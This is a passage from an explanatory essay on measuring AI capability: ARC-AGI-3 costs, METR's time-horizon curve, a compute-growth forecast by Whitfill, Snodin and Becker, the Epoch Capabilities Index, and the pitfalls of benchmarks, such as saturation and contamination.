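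Astra also cost more than the human testers. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Even if the hidden test included all 110 of ARC-AGI-3's non-public games, Astra's best run cost about $170 per game, roughly ten times the $18 paid to a person who finished. At electricity prices, the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

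### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon puts ability on a scale that people can relate to. Skilled professionals do a set of software and research tasks while METR times them, and then AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed more often on tasks that people finish quickly. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)**

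Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 16-hour one. These hours measure how long a skilled person would take, and the model may take only minutes.

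The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, faster than the average of 196 days that Tadepalli gives for 2019 to 2025. It grew 3.6-fold a year over the whole period and 6.9-fold a year in the later part. The 80 percent horizon is much shorter but has the same doubling time, so the trend doesn't depend on the choice of success rate.

The newest values are unreliable because METR has too few long tasks to test the newest models well. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks around that length and some longer ones that the model mostly fails. Otherwise a few successes or failures can move the result by many hours. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours aren't reliable with its current tasks. METR can therefore show that recent models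 have passed 16 hours, but not by how much.

### From compute growth to longer horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the most explicit argument that growth in compute drives growth in the time horizon. It starts with the exponential growth of both METR's horizon and the compute that developers use for training and experiments, then connects the two trends in three steps.

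First, the horizon H depends only on effective compute, here training compute C times the compute-equivalent gain A:

**H = F(A × C)**

Second, better methods come from experiments, which take compute of their own, E:

**rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The number λ measures how much progress speeds up when experiments use more compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows steadily at λ/β times that rate.

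Third, suppose that training and experiments each keep a constant share of total compute. Then

**growth rate of H = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute**

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Since both trends have been steady, s must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

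Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With unchanged methods, ten times the training compute would multiply the horizon by 2.8. Ten times the total compute would multiply it by 7.7, counting the effect of better methods found through extra experiments.

To check whether s is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods barely changed. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in the horizon within each family, or 95 percent after correcting for how well each model balanced size and training text. But the test covered only two families, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off in the largest models.

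The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply slower growth from about 2028. A horizon of one month at 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

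The weakest assumption is that only compute limits the search for better methods. This leaves out researchers, and therefore the possibility that AI systems take over enough research to speed it up without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model applies only until that happens. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45 percent.

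Recent estimates also cast doubt on the assumption of steady trends. In their data, OpenAI's total compute and its models' horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute grew only 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. If each dollar also bought 50% more compute, research compute grew about 2.7-fold, and under the model the horizon should have grown by a similar factor. METR's trend since 2023 is 6.9-fold growth a year. One year of estimates for one company can't refute the model, especially since compute takes time to turn into finished AI systems, but the gap suggests that compute and the horizon are less closely linked than their similar long-run growth rates imply.

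Even if the derivation is right, it makes compute a cause of progress rather than a measure of it. Tadepalli reads the same work as attributing 46 percent of the growth in the horizon to better methods and the rest to compute.

### One scale from many tests

A single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by linking many benchmarks of different difficulty, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed. It assumes that

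**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))**

The number a sets how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. Two models that took different tests can still get comparable numbers, as long as other models have taken both tests. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15 percent more intelligence than a score of 130. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, much as Celsius fixed his scale to water.

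For the same reason, nobody can directly compare a percentage rise in the index with a percentage rise in compute. A fairer comparison is the number of index points gained per tenfold increase in training compute. At the trend of 5-fold growth a year, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. The index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which equals about 20 points per tenfold increase. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year, or fewer than 9 per tenfold increase. The 20-point figure is probably too low, since compute grew more slowly than the trend for part of that time.

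GPT-5 is a clearer example. It very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it would have scored lower if compute measured capability. Instead, on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, it improved on GPT-4.5 by slightly more than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4.

The index is a single number, so it can't show that a model is brilliant at mathematics but poor at using a website. Only the few benchmarks that the best models haven't yet mastered can distinguish between them, so a model that happens to suit those benchmarks will look more capable overall.

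### What can go wrong with a test

Direct measures have problems that operation counts don't, most obviously saturation. Claude Opus 5 gets 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so a model twice as good at such puzzles could score at most 2.5 points higher. Compute has no maximum, which is one reason its growth is easier to chart.

Another problem is contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. Hidden questions help, but only 11 of the 82 papers that Vahdati and colleagues surveyed reported both public and hidden results. On ARC-AGI-1, the hidden scores were 10.8 points lower on average, and 37.8 points lower in one case. Small samples can also inflate scores. Systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks averaged 65.6 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for those tested on more.

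Hidden questions don't prevent targeted training. The NVARC team generated more than 100,000 artificial puzzles to train its system. This is a legitimate way to win a competition, but Chollet designed the test not to reward this kind of practice. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 likewise prevent systems from memorising solutions but not from training on similar games.

The result also depends on which tasks the designers choose. METR's tasks are mostly software work, which computers can check and companies train their models to do. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. None of these tests measures navigation in the physical world, such as finding the way home across a field.

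Chollet's foundation has proposed a standard that avoids having to choose particular tasks. When it reported o3's results in 2024, it wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, how long a new test stays hard for AI is a measure of progress. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a system passed 85 percent. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about eleven months before one came within half a point of that mark, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months with the Provider Adapter harness. The comparison is rough, because companies gave much more attention to the later versions and ARC-AGI-3 has a different scoring rule. The foundation could still find plenty of suitable tasks in the physical world, such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, which most people can do and most robots can't.
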